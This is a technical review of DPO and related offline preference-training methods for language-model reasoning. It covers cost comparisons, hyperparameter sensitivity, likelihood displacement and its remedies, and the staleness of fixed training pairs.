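Each accuracy is an average over 32 solutions per problem. The gain on the 2024 problems equals about one and a half of the 30 problems, and the gain on the 2025 problems equals less than half a problem. The model already had most of its ability after SFT on a stronger model's solutions. The improvement came mainly on problems that needed more than 32,000 tokens, and the solutions became 36% and 53% longer, so the finished model needs more computation to run.

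These results show that a fixed set of the model's own solutions can still improve a strong model. They do not support the abstract's claim that the method is more stable and efficient than GRPO, because Lu and colleagues did not train the same model with GRPO. They compared their model with others built on Qwen2.5-32B, which had different SFT data. They expect offline training to work best for refining a model that is already strong, because offline training is limited by the best solutions in its dataset and cannot build on new ones as the model improves.

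### OffSeeker

Generation is even more expensive when a model has to act in the outside world. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent, which answers difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages over many steps. Training such an agent online requires live searches, which cost money and can fail when too many run at once.

Zhou and colleagues first measured this cost by running GRPO on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 128 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, at $1 per thousand searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs.

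They then trained OffSeeker, also with 8 billion parameters, entirely offline. After SFT on 33,000 records of successful research by other models, the agent made several attempts at each task. A language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Zhou and colleagues paired each of the two best with each of the two worst and kept the pairs in which the chosen attempt scored higher. This gave about 21,000 pairs for standard DPO. Because the labels reflect these scores, the chosen attempt did not need to have the correct answer.

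DPO improved scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on GAIA, a test for assistants that use tools, where the score rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. The text-only version of GAIA has 103 questions, so this gain is four questions.

The OffSeeker paper's title says that online reinforcement learning is "not all you need" for research agents, and the comparison with other systems gives this some support. WebExplorer-8B, trained partly online, scored higher than OffSeeker on three benchmarks and lower on the other three. But WebSailor-v2, another agent in the comparison, gained far more from online reinforcement learning than OffSeeker did from DPO. On BrowseComp-ZH, which tests searches for obscure facts on the Chinese web, WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, while OffSeeker rose from 24.2% to 26.6%. This difference can't be attributed to the training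 method alone, because WebSailor-v2 is a larger model with different data, and nobody trained OffSeeker's SFT model to completion with both methods.

The cost comparison also favours offline training too much. Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's additional search cost as zero, which leaves out the searches needed to make its data. In a sample of their tasks, an agent averaged 11.2 tool calls per question. At that rate, the 33,000 SFT records required about 370,000 tool calls. If all of these were searches at the same price, they cost about $370, slightly more than the searches for the 50 steps of GRPO. Hardware was probably the larger part of the GRPO bill, since the 50 steps took roughly 1,100 to 1,600 GPU-hours. Even at one dollar per GPU-hour, that is at least three times the cost of the searches. The stronger argument for the offline approach is that its data can be reused. Zhou and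 colleagues published theirs, so other researchers can train on them without running any searches.

### Tuning

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a method that needs little tuning. It has fewer settings than PPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists seven critical settings for PPO, including the clipping range, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of passes over each batch. The two most important settings in DPO are beta and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends starting with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.00001, which is lower than for SFT. TRL users can start training with a few lines of code.

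Getting good results with DPO is harder. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3 on about 259,000 general preference pairs, with 10 to 18 combinations of beta and learning rate for each size. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were 295 Elo points apart in chat quality, so the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The best combination improved on the SFT model by only 176 points, so the worst left the model worse than before DPO.

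Settings that worked in one case often failed in another. The combination of settings that was best overall for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the shared combinations for the 4-billion-parameter model. When Mahadik and colleagues changed the dataset, the settings that had been best on the first dataset were the worst for the two largest models. The loss on held-out pairs was little help in choosing settings. On a scale from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst, choosing the combination with the lowest loss gave an average of 0.62 for chat quality and 0.50 for a group of standard tests that included GSM8K.

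A short trial on the actual model and data was more useful, because after 30% of training the combinations already ranked similarly to how they did at the end, especially for the smaller models. This matters for the computing time DPO needs, since one full run on the 14-billion-parameter model took about 165 GPU-hours and Mahadik and colleagues tried 17 combinations.

Their study ran each combination only once and did not use pairs from an answer checker. For reasoning, researchers can measure accuracy on held-out problems directly, so they don't need to rely on the loss, which is a poor guide, or on uncertain judgements of chat replies. Some tasks are also less sensitive to these settings. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used pairs of correct and incorrect labels for whether two sentences mean the same thing. It found that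 changing beta made only a modest difference and the learning rate had little effect. But each response was a single label, so the result may not apply to solutions with thousands of tokens.

Part of the difficulty is that beta does two things. As the gradient formula shows, it controls how soon the updates on a pair fade, and it also multiplies the gradient. With a simple optimiser, halving beta halves the first update, just as halving the learning rate would. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model. The usual explanation is that a smaller beta lets the model move further from the reference. In the experiment, the model moved furthest at a beta of 0.002. It moved less at 0.01, as expected, but below 0.002 the updates became so weak that it barely moved.

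Kruzhilov also shows why loss values are misleading when beta varies. The loss depends only on the margin, so a relative shift of 8 with a beta of 0.1 and one of 80 with a beta of 0.01 both give a loss of 0.371, although the second model has changed far more. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that has the same optimum but removes beta's direct effect on the size of the updates.

The Adam optimiser cancels much of this effect because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, epsilon, so small gradients still produce updates of normal size. With TRL's default epsilon of 0.00000001, a steady gradient of 0.0001 and one of 0.000001 produce almost the same update. In DPO the gradients shrink as the model learns to separate the pairs, and Adam scales them back up, including any noise they contain. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the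 sudden divergence they often saw in DPO, which they reduced by raising epsilon to 0.0001 for mathematics. At that value, the larger gradient produces half the normal update and the smaller one about 1%. Beta then affects the size of the updates again, so a researcher who changes epsilon may have to retune the other settings.

Long solutions cause two further problems. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the problem and solution together, so it would cut off the final answer in most of the solutions that Lu and colleagues used. The margin also adds up changes over all tokens, so a beta that works for short solutions may make the updates fade too early on long ones. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a relative shift of 50. If the two solutions contribute equally, the average change per token is about 0.08 for solutions of 300 tokens but only 0.0008 for solutions of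 30,000. TRL offers a version of the loss that divides by the number of tokens, as the loss used by Lu and colleagues does.

Online methods also need tuning, and Lu and colleagues describe them as prone to collapse and divergence. DPO's practical advantage is that a failed offline run wastes less computation, since the next run can reuse the same pairs.

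## What incorrect solutions teach, and how they can make correct ones less likely

An incorrect solution often resembles a correct one except for a single mistake. Both may define the same variables and set up the same equation, so a model that learns to imitate the correct solution also becomes more likely to write most of the incorrect one. DPO can separate the two because it pushes the correct solution's probability up and the incorrect one's down. But because the solutions are so similar, lowering the probability of the incorrect one can also lower that of the correct one.

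### Why imitating correct solutions is not enough

Lin and Han's *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) explains the problem by splitting both solutions at the point where they diverge. Each solution's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the shared opening and its own ending. Suppose SFT on the correct solution raises the log-probability of the opening from −12 to −8 and that of the correct ending from −6 to −5, and leaves the incorrect ending at −8. The correct solution rises from −18 to −13, but the incorrect one also rises, from −20 to −16, which makes it about 55 times as likely as before.

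Lin and Han built about 4,000 pairs by having a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B while changing only the faulty steps. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the corrected versions alone, the original wrong solutions also became more likely. Pang and colleagues found the same with solutions sampled from the model being trained. During SFT on correct GSM8K solutions, the log-probabilities of the incorrect ones also rose and stayed close to those of the correct ones.

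Training against incorrect solutions can therefore improve a model more than imitating correct ones alone. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, compared rejection fine-tuning with repeated rounds of DPO on four models that solve problems by writing and running Python code. All four had already had SFT on similar problems. Rejection fine-tuning raised their GSM8K accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, and DPO raised it by 2.2 to 6.4.

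### Six losses on the same solutions

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, examined what different losses do to a model's weights. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used one set of solutions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written to about 40,000 maths problems, four per problem. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six losses:

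- SFT on all the solutions, correct or not
- Rejection fine-tuning on the correct ones
- DFT, which weights each token by its current probability
- RIFT, which weights each solution by its reward
- An offline version of GRPO
- DPO

They then compared the weight changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. SFT, rejection fine-tuning and RIFT changed the weights in nearly the same direction, with similarities of about 0.97. Offline GRPO had a similarity of about 0.74 to this cluster and DFT 0.57 to SFT, but DPO had only about 0.06. DPO also scored 93.5% on GSM8K, compared with 87% to 88% for the other five.

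This looks like strong evidence for learning from incorrect solutions, but the untrained model already scored 94.0%. DPO preserved the model's accuracy while the other losses reduced it. Nikolich and colleagues also retrained several of the adapters under one consistent procedure and added online GRPO:

| | GSM8K | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.0% | 16.7% |
| SFT | 87.6% | 6.7% |
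| Offline GRPO | 87.3% | 6.7% |
| DPO | 94.2% | 13.3% |
| Online GRPO | 93.7% | 20.0% |

In the original comparison, the model trained with DPO solved nine of the 30 problems (30.0%) on the 2026 AIME. The retrained version solved four, one fewer than the model solved before training.

DPO may have done less damage because it changed the model less. Its learning rate was a tenth of that used for the other offline losses, and it trained on about 1,800 pairs, whereas they trained on about 75,000 solutions. Its total change to the weights was 13 times smaller than SFT's. Training on incorrect solutions can't be the whole explanation, because RIFT and offline GRPO also did so and still lost accuracy.

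An experiment by Lin and Han suggests another possible cause. They trained on correct solutions alone, applying DPO's implicit reward through the loss −log σ(β × log[π(correct)/πref(correct)]). As in DPO, the updates shrink as the solution becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. This loss preserved Qwen3-8B's ability to follow instructions about as well as DPO did, whereas ordinary SFT on the same solutions steadily reduced it. The shrinking updates, rather than the incorrect solutions, may therefore explain much of what DPO preserved in the ICML study.

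The different direction of DPO's weight change is also hard to interpret. The lower learning rate probably explains only part of it, since changing SFT's learning rate tenfold gave a similarity of about 0.55. But two SFT runs that differed only in random seed had a similarity as low as 0.07, even though the models behaved alike. Online GRPO's change was also nearly perpendicular to SFT's, with a similarity of 0.025. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current model moves the weights away from the SFT direction far more than GRPO's loss does.

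### How the loss can improve while both solutions become less likely

As the earlier example showed, the DPO loss can fall even while the correct solution becomes less likely. The table sets that case (outcome B) beside the original one (outcome A), with beta still at 0.1:

| | Correct solution | Incorrect solution | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 |
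| Outcome A | −38 | −44 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Outcome B | −45 | −51 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

In outcome A, the correct solution becomes about seven times as likely as before. In outcome B, it becomes about 150 times less likely, but the loss is the same because the incorrect solution becomes less likely by an even larger factor.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as it reduces the loss. Other researchers had already seen such falls in several studies.

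Probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the two solutions lose goes to other texts, which may include other correct solutions. The pass rate is the total probability of all correct solutions, and a single solution with a log-probability of −40 contributes almost nothing to it. A fall in the probability of the sampled solutions is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the model has become less accurate.

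### Why similar solutions are prone to displacement

If two solutions have the same opening, its log-probability appears in both halves of the margin and cancels. The DPO loss therefore doesn't directly penalise making the opening less likely. Outcome B could arise if the log-probability of the shared opening fell by 9, that of the correct ending rose by 4 and that of the incorrect ending fell by 4. After the opening, the model would then favour the correct ending much more strongly over the incorrect one, but it would produce that opening less often.

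After the correct and incorrect solutions diverge, they may still use many of the same symbols and phrases in slightly different contexts. Because the same parameters produce every token, an update that makes these less likely in the incorrect solution can also make them less likely in the correct one, and can lower the probability of the opening that the two solutions share.

A little vector arithmetic shows when this happens. Let g₊ be the gradient of the correct solution's log-probability and g₋ that of the incorrect one's. A simple optimiser moves the parameters in the direction g₊ − g₋. For a small step, the correct solution's log-probability changes in proportion to

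g₊ · g₊ − g₊ · g₋

The first term is the squared length of g₊. The second is large if the gradients are long and point in similar directions. Suppose g₊ has length 1, g₋ has length 1.5 and their dot product is 1.2. The log-probability of the correct solution then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and that of the incorrect one by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 0.85. If the gradients had equal length, a small step on this pair could not make the correct solution less likely.

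In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that the updates for chosen and rejected responses opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on film reviews or chat data. On MATH, incorrect solutions also had consistently larger gradients than correct ones.

Training tends to increase this imbalance. When the model's score for a token rises slightly, the token's log-probability rises by 1 − p times that amount, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 0.9 when p is 0.1. As DPO makes an incorrect solution less likely, that solution's gradient can therefore grow and outweigh the correct solution's gradient.

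Razin and colleagues derived a similar formula that is easier to compute. At each position, a model produces a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Let H₊ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and H₋ the sum over the rejected one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The fall was always larger in groups with higher scores, and in the group with the lowest scores the chosen responses became more likely.

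The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls in likelihood, so shared wording alone is not a reliable guide. A long rejected response tends to have a high score because the embeddings of different responses usually have a positive product. Razin and colleagues used chat data, and their ranking has yet to be checked on pairs from an answer checker, where the shared text is often a worked calculation.

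Some pairs give DPO almost nothing to learn from. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found an UltraFeedback pair whose chosen and rejected answers were both "Female." Answer checking rules out identical pairs, because the final answers must differ, but it still allows two long solutions that differ by one digit.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to worse ones. For example, displacement is benign if a model stops writing "half of 48 is 24" and writes "48 / 2 = 24" instead.

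They produced both effects with one-token responses to prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained three small models with DPO on one prompt and one preference pair at a time. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, on average over ten prompts. Most of that probability moved to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

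These results show that displacement can occur even with short responses and few training examples. The cause is how a model scores each token, which is by multiplying the token's own vector by the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this can favour the opposite meaning. Let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" (4, −1) and "Yes" (−4, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2). A step of (−1, 2) lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 6, but raises that of "Yes" by 6. "No" has gained relative to "Never", as DPO is designed to ensure, but "Yes" has gained the most because the subtraction removed most of what "No" and "Never" have in common.

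Razin and colleagues then showed the same effect in safety training. They sampled two replies to each unsafe prompt and used DPO to try to make refusals more likely. Instead, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO therefore often trained the model to prefer one refusal over a very similar one, and probability shifted to harmful replies. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful reply generally had lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two harmful replies.

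An answer checker never pairs two responses of the same kind, which removes the main cause of the fall in refusals. But two solutions with different answers can still share much more text than a refusal and a harmful reply do.

Filtering also discards data, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes the need for it. The paper presents a training method that keeps difficult pairs, including those that cause displacement, and reports better results on chat data than two losses designed to prevent displacement.

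### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang and colleagues studied displacement in mathematics and proposed a simple remedy. Their method, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards the model for keeping correct solutions likely:

loss = DPO loss − α × log π(correct) / (number of tokens in the correct solution)

The added term is the SFT loss, averaged over the tokens. Pang and colleagues set α to 1. As described earlier, they sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Llama-2-70B-chat and made ten pairs per problem. They ran similar experiments on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives accuracy after one round:

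| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO after that SFT | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, the term raised accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1%. The log-probability of the correct solutions rose during training with the term and fell without it, especially when DPO started from the SFT model.

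Standard DPO made correct solutions less likely both when accuracy rose and when it fell. It raised GSM8K accuracy by 6.2 points over the starting model, but lowered it by 4.9 points when training started from the SFT model. Doing SFT first was therefore no substitute for including the term throughout training.

The benefit of incorrect solutions also varied by dataset. DPO with the added term scored 7.9 points higher than SFT on the correct solutions on GSM8K, but only 0.9 points higher on MATH. Standard DPO scored lower than SFT on both, so on these problems the incorrect solutions helped only when the loss also kept the correct ones from becoming less likely.

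Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure for four rounds. In each round, they sampled new solutions from the latest model, made new pairs and used that model as both the starting point and the reference. They raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds, hoping to still get enough incorrect solutions.

| Round | GSM8K accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 17.5 points |
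| 2 | 78.0% | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 81.1% | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 81.6% | 0.5 points |

More data alone did not produce these gains. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in the first round, accuracy reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. However, they doubled the data by making twenty pairs per problem instead of ten, which adds comparisons but not necessarily new solutions. A second round therefore helped more than extra pairings, but the test does not separate the effect of newer solutions from that of more varied ones.

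### When the added term hurts

Xiong and colleagues added the same kind of term to their rounds of DPO and got the opposite result. Their main model, Gemma-1.1-it-7B, had first gone through three passes of SFT on about 510,000 solutions written by another model. After three rounds of DPO, it scored 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH. With the added term, it scored 81.7% and 49.5%.

The term kept the correct solutions more likely, although accuracy was lower with it. During the third round, the average log-probability of correct solutions was −126 with the term and −166 without it. For incorrect solutions, the averages were −222 and −350.

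Xiong and colleagues suggest that the term helps models that have had too little SFT. To test this, they repeated the experiment starting from a version of Gemma with only 100 steps of SFT, enough to learn to use Python. One round of DPO then gave 57.8% on GSM8K and 27.9% on MATH, and adding the term raised these scores to 61.0% and 30.1%. The chat model that Pang and colleagues used had not been trained on such problems, so it may have benefited for the same reason.

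This explanation makes sense because the added term is itself SFT. Imitation helps a model that has not yet learned the format and basic methods more than it helps one that has already seen half a million solutions. For the latter, further imitation may also reduce the variety of its own solutions, which matters when the next round depends on them. With the term, Xiong and colleagues got their best model in the second round rather than the third.

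But the two Gemma experiments also differ in the number of training rounds. Xiong and colleagues evaluated the fully trained model after three rounds and the undertrained model after only one. The term could therefore help in the first round and do harm later, regardless of the amount of SFT. Pang and colleagues compared training with and without the term only in the first round, so their results don't settle this.

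SFT cannot be the only difference, since the term also helped Pang and colleagues when they started from a model trained on correct solutions. Their settings may have caused more displacement, which would give the term more to prevent. They used a higher learning rate (0.0000007 compared with 0.0000004), allowed up to 5,000 updates and used ten pairs per problem. Xiong and colleagues used one pair per problem and usually got their best model within 150 to 600 updates.

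Newer comparisons are mixed as well. Oh and colleagues trained three models on their own solutions to MATH problems and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. The added term lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 47.9% to 45.3% and changed the other two models' averages by less than 0.2 points. If too little SFT were the deciding factor, the term should have helped Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no separate SFT stage. It raised that model's accuracy on GSM8K from 85.1% to 88.6% but lowered it on MATH-500 from 69.4% to 64.7%. Lanchantin and colleagues also found no benefit from the term in their DPO runs.

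The same α can give the added term very different strengths, depending on whether the term sums or averages the log-probabilities of the tokens. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking DPO* that with α at 1 and beta at 0.1, the term outweighs DPO's push on the chosen response by at least a factor of ten. That is true if the term is a sum. Pang and colleagues divide by the number of tokens, which reverses the balance. For a correct solution of 300 tokens, the added term has a weight of 1/300, or about 0.003, while DPO's weight starts at 0.05, which is 15 times as large. The added term becomes the stronger of the two only at a margin of about 3.4.

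### DPO-Positive and later remedies

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the correct solution becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It subtracts a penalty from the margin:

penalty = λ × β × max(0, log[πref(correct)/π(correct)])

In outcome A, the correct solution has become more likely, so the penalty is zero and the loss is still 0.371. In outcome B, the correct solution has lost 5 units. If λ is 5, the penalty is 2.5, the adjusted margin is −1.7 and the loss is 1.87, much higher than the 0.693 at the start of training. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) notes that Pal and colleagues used values of λ from 5 to 500.

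Cho and colleagues point out that the penalty does not remove the underlying problem, because a larger fall in the likelihood of the incorrect solution can still offset a fall in that of the correct one. In the example, the adjusted margin returns to 0.8 if the incorrect solution falls by 38 units instead of 13. The penalty also adds no incentive to make the correct solution more likely than it was at the start.

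The effect of DPO-Positive on reasoning varies widely between models. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 45.6% with standard DPO to 47.2%, but lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 47.9% to 44.9%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed at 25.0%, well below the 29.6% it scored before any training.

Several later methods limit how much the model can lower its loss by making the rejected response less likely. DPO-Shift multiplies the change in that response's log-probability by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.9, outcome A has a margin of 0.74 and outcome B has a margin of 0.67, so outcome A now has the lower loss. Yang and colleagues show that a smaller factor makes the chosen response more likely but reduces the separation between the chosen and rejected responses.

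Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO sets a firmer limit on how much suppressing the rejected response can contribute to the relative shift. In the margin, it replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. An equal mixture can never fall below half the reference probability, so suppression can contribute at most 0.69 units. A shift of 8, as in the example, would require the correct solution to gain at least 7.3. Cho and colleagues also prove that for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step.

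Lin and Han instead score the two solutions separately, with the loss

−log σ(reward of correct) − log σ(−reward of incorrect)

where the rewards are DPO's implicit rewards. Outcome A gives 1.04 and outcome B 1.22, compared with 1.39 at the start. Displacement still reduces the loss, but by less than a genuine gain for the correct solution. In their main experiments, Lin and Han used a variant that first subtracts a running average of the rewards of both kinds of solution. This weakens the protection, because if all solutions become less likely together, the average falls with them. Their complete method improved Qwen3-8B by 6.2% on average, but it also used the corrected solutions from Gemini, so the loss cannot take all the credit.

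Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compared several remedies on a chat dataset with a small model, Pythia-410M. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a rejected response once its tokens have become improbable. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. The table gives changes in log-probability from the SFT model:

| | Chosen responses | Chosen relative to rejected | Unrelated responses |
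|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | +14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | +14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | +8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | +7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | +8.5 | −1.4 |

DPO separated chosen responses from rejected ones well, but it also made the chosen responses and unrelated ones much less likely. Over the same period, the model's most likely output gained 5.9 units. IPO's finite target prevented most of the fall in likelihood, although Razin and colleagues found in their single-token experiments that IPO can also cause harmful displacement.

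Gate-DPO would need different settings for mathematics. By default, one version halves the push when the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities falls to 0.1. A model often gives its own solutions a much higher average. A 300-token solution would have to lose about 660 units of log-probability to fall from an average of 0.9 to 0.1, far more than in any of the examples above.

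Other proposals change the theory behind the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two responses from changing. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance.

Oh and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on reasoning, although they changed the loss of Lu and colleagues rather than DPO. That loss already weakens the push against an incorrect solution as the solution becomes less likely, but Oh and colleagues found that the push weakens too late. Correct and incorrect solutions both became steadily less likely, and accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 updates.

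Future policy approximation estimates where training is heading. It extrapolates the change in the model's scores relative to the reference model and uses the resulting probabilities as weights. If an incorrect solution is becoming improbable, the method weakens the push against it in advance. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 46.3% to 51.8%, compared with 47.9% for DPO. It also beat DPO on the other two models, by 3.8 and 1.2 points.

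Halving the push against every incorrect solution lowered the average to 45.1%. Applying the new weights only to incorrect solutions gave 47.9%, but applying them only to correct solutions made the model collapse to 18.6%. These results suggest that the timing of the push matters more than its overall strength.

Xiong and colleagues improved their model's reasoning without changing the DPO loss. With a learning rate of 0.000001, DPO destroyed the model's reasoning within a few updates. With a rate of 0.0000002 or 0.0000004 and new solutions sampled for each round, it improved accuracy. They explain that a freshly sampled incorrect solution is still fairly likely under the model, so its gradient does not yet overwhelm the correct solution's gradient. A low learning rate preserves this balance for longer.

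## What happens when the model changes and the dataset does not

Xiong and colleagues sampled new incorrect solutions for each round of training. Standard DPO uses the same pairs throughout training. These pairs contain mistakes that a model made before training, but during training the model can stop making those mistakes and begin to make others.

Researchers call this ageing of the data "staleness". *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for online training, measures it as how many versions the model that generated a solution is behind the model being trained. If the starting model generated all the pairs, the lag is 0 at the first update and 999 at the thousandth. DORA keeps the lag below a fixed limit, but in offline training it grows until training stops. The lag is only a rough guide to how much the model has changed, because a hundred small updates may change the model less than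 ten large ones.

### Staleness, coverage and quality

Staleness, poor coverage and poor quality are separate problems that are easy to confuse. Coverage is how far the data include the responses the trained model might produce, and quality is how good those responses are. A single new solution to each problem is not stale, but it covers very little. A large collection saved over a long training run covers much more, but most of it is stale by the end. Solutions from a stronger model may be excellent but unlike anything the model in training would write. They are off-policy, but they have no lag in DORA's sense, because the stronger model was never a version of the one in training.

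Sampling again from the current model fixes staleness, while drawing more solutions or raising the temperature improves coverage. Improving quality requires a better generator. Most experiments change several of these properties at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference in accuracy.

### Old mistakes and new ones

At a margin of 4, a pair's gradient weight is only about 0.018, so further training on that pair changes the model very little. Meanwhile, the mistakes the model still makes may appear in few pairs or none.

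Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, makes mistake A 50% of the time and makes mistake B 10% of the time. About five in six of its incorrect solutions contain mistake A, and so do five in six of the pairs. If training eliminates mistake A and the other outcomes keep their proportions, the model is right 80% of the time and makes mistake B 20% of the time. Pairs built from new samples would then all contain mistake B, while most of the fixed pairs still contain mistake A. The fixed pairs may not include mistake B at all, since there is a 43% chance that it doesn't appear in eight samples from the starting model.

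Verma and Ravindran give an example from GRPO training. A school has 110 chairs in rows of 11 and expects 70 students. It wants complete rows with as few empty seats as possible, so it needs seven rows and should remove 33 chairs. Before training, one of the model's incorrect solutions rounded 70/11 down to six rows and removed 44 chairs. After 150 updates, an incorrect solution found the right number of rows but then subtracted 70 from 110, which gives the number of empty seats. After 1,000 updates, all eight sampled solutions were correct. A pair that taught the model to round up would have helped little after 150 updates, because the model was making a different mistake by then.

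Online methods can also train on stale data, because many systems generate new solutions while training on earlier ones. *GAC* (2026) tested GRPO and related methods with a lag of 16 versions. On seven reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.8% with no lag. With the 16-version lag, existing methods for off-policy data scored four to five points lower, while the paper's own correction reached 53.7%. At a lag of 32, uncorrected GRPO collapsed. *COPC* (2026) introduced another correction, which gave similar final accuracy on the 2025 AIME at lags from 8 to 64.

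A lag of dozens of versions between the model that generated the data and the model being trained need not do much harm if the method accounts for it. Standard DPO does not, and an offline run can last for hundreds or thousands of updates.

### How DPO can reach its minimum loss with a bad model

Fixed pairs also provide no information about responses outside the dataset. The earlier three-response example from Xu and colleagues shows how much freedom this leaves. Its only pair ranks the first response above the second, and the reference model produces each of these half the time and never produces the third.

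Let a and b be the trained model's probabilities for the first and second responses. The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and the DPO loss is

loss = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The probability of the third response does not appear in this formula. With β at 0.1, several possible models have these losses:

| First response | Second response | Third response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
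| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.589 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 89.99% | 0.406 |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A model that nearly always gives the third response has a lower loss than one that gives the preferred response 90% of the time. PPO cannot reach the solution in the fourth row because the KL penalty would be infinite.

The example depends on strong assumptions. Real language models rarely give a response exactly zero probability, so the penalty would be finite, though still large. If the reference model gave the third response one time in a million, moving 90% of the probability to that response would incur a penalty of about 1.2 with β at 0.1, which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct solution.

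Xu and colleagues also assume that the first response always beats the second. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that this requires an infinite difference in reward, which is unnatural for human preferences. But with an answer checker, a correct solution does always beat an incorrect one, as Oh and colleagues point out. So the assumption is more realistic for mathematics than for chat.

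The example is also limited because it shows what the loss permits, not what training will do. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third unchanged. If the first two scores started equal, the third response would become less likely. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so the third can become more likely, as "Yes" did in the earlier example of likelihood displacement.

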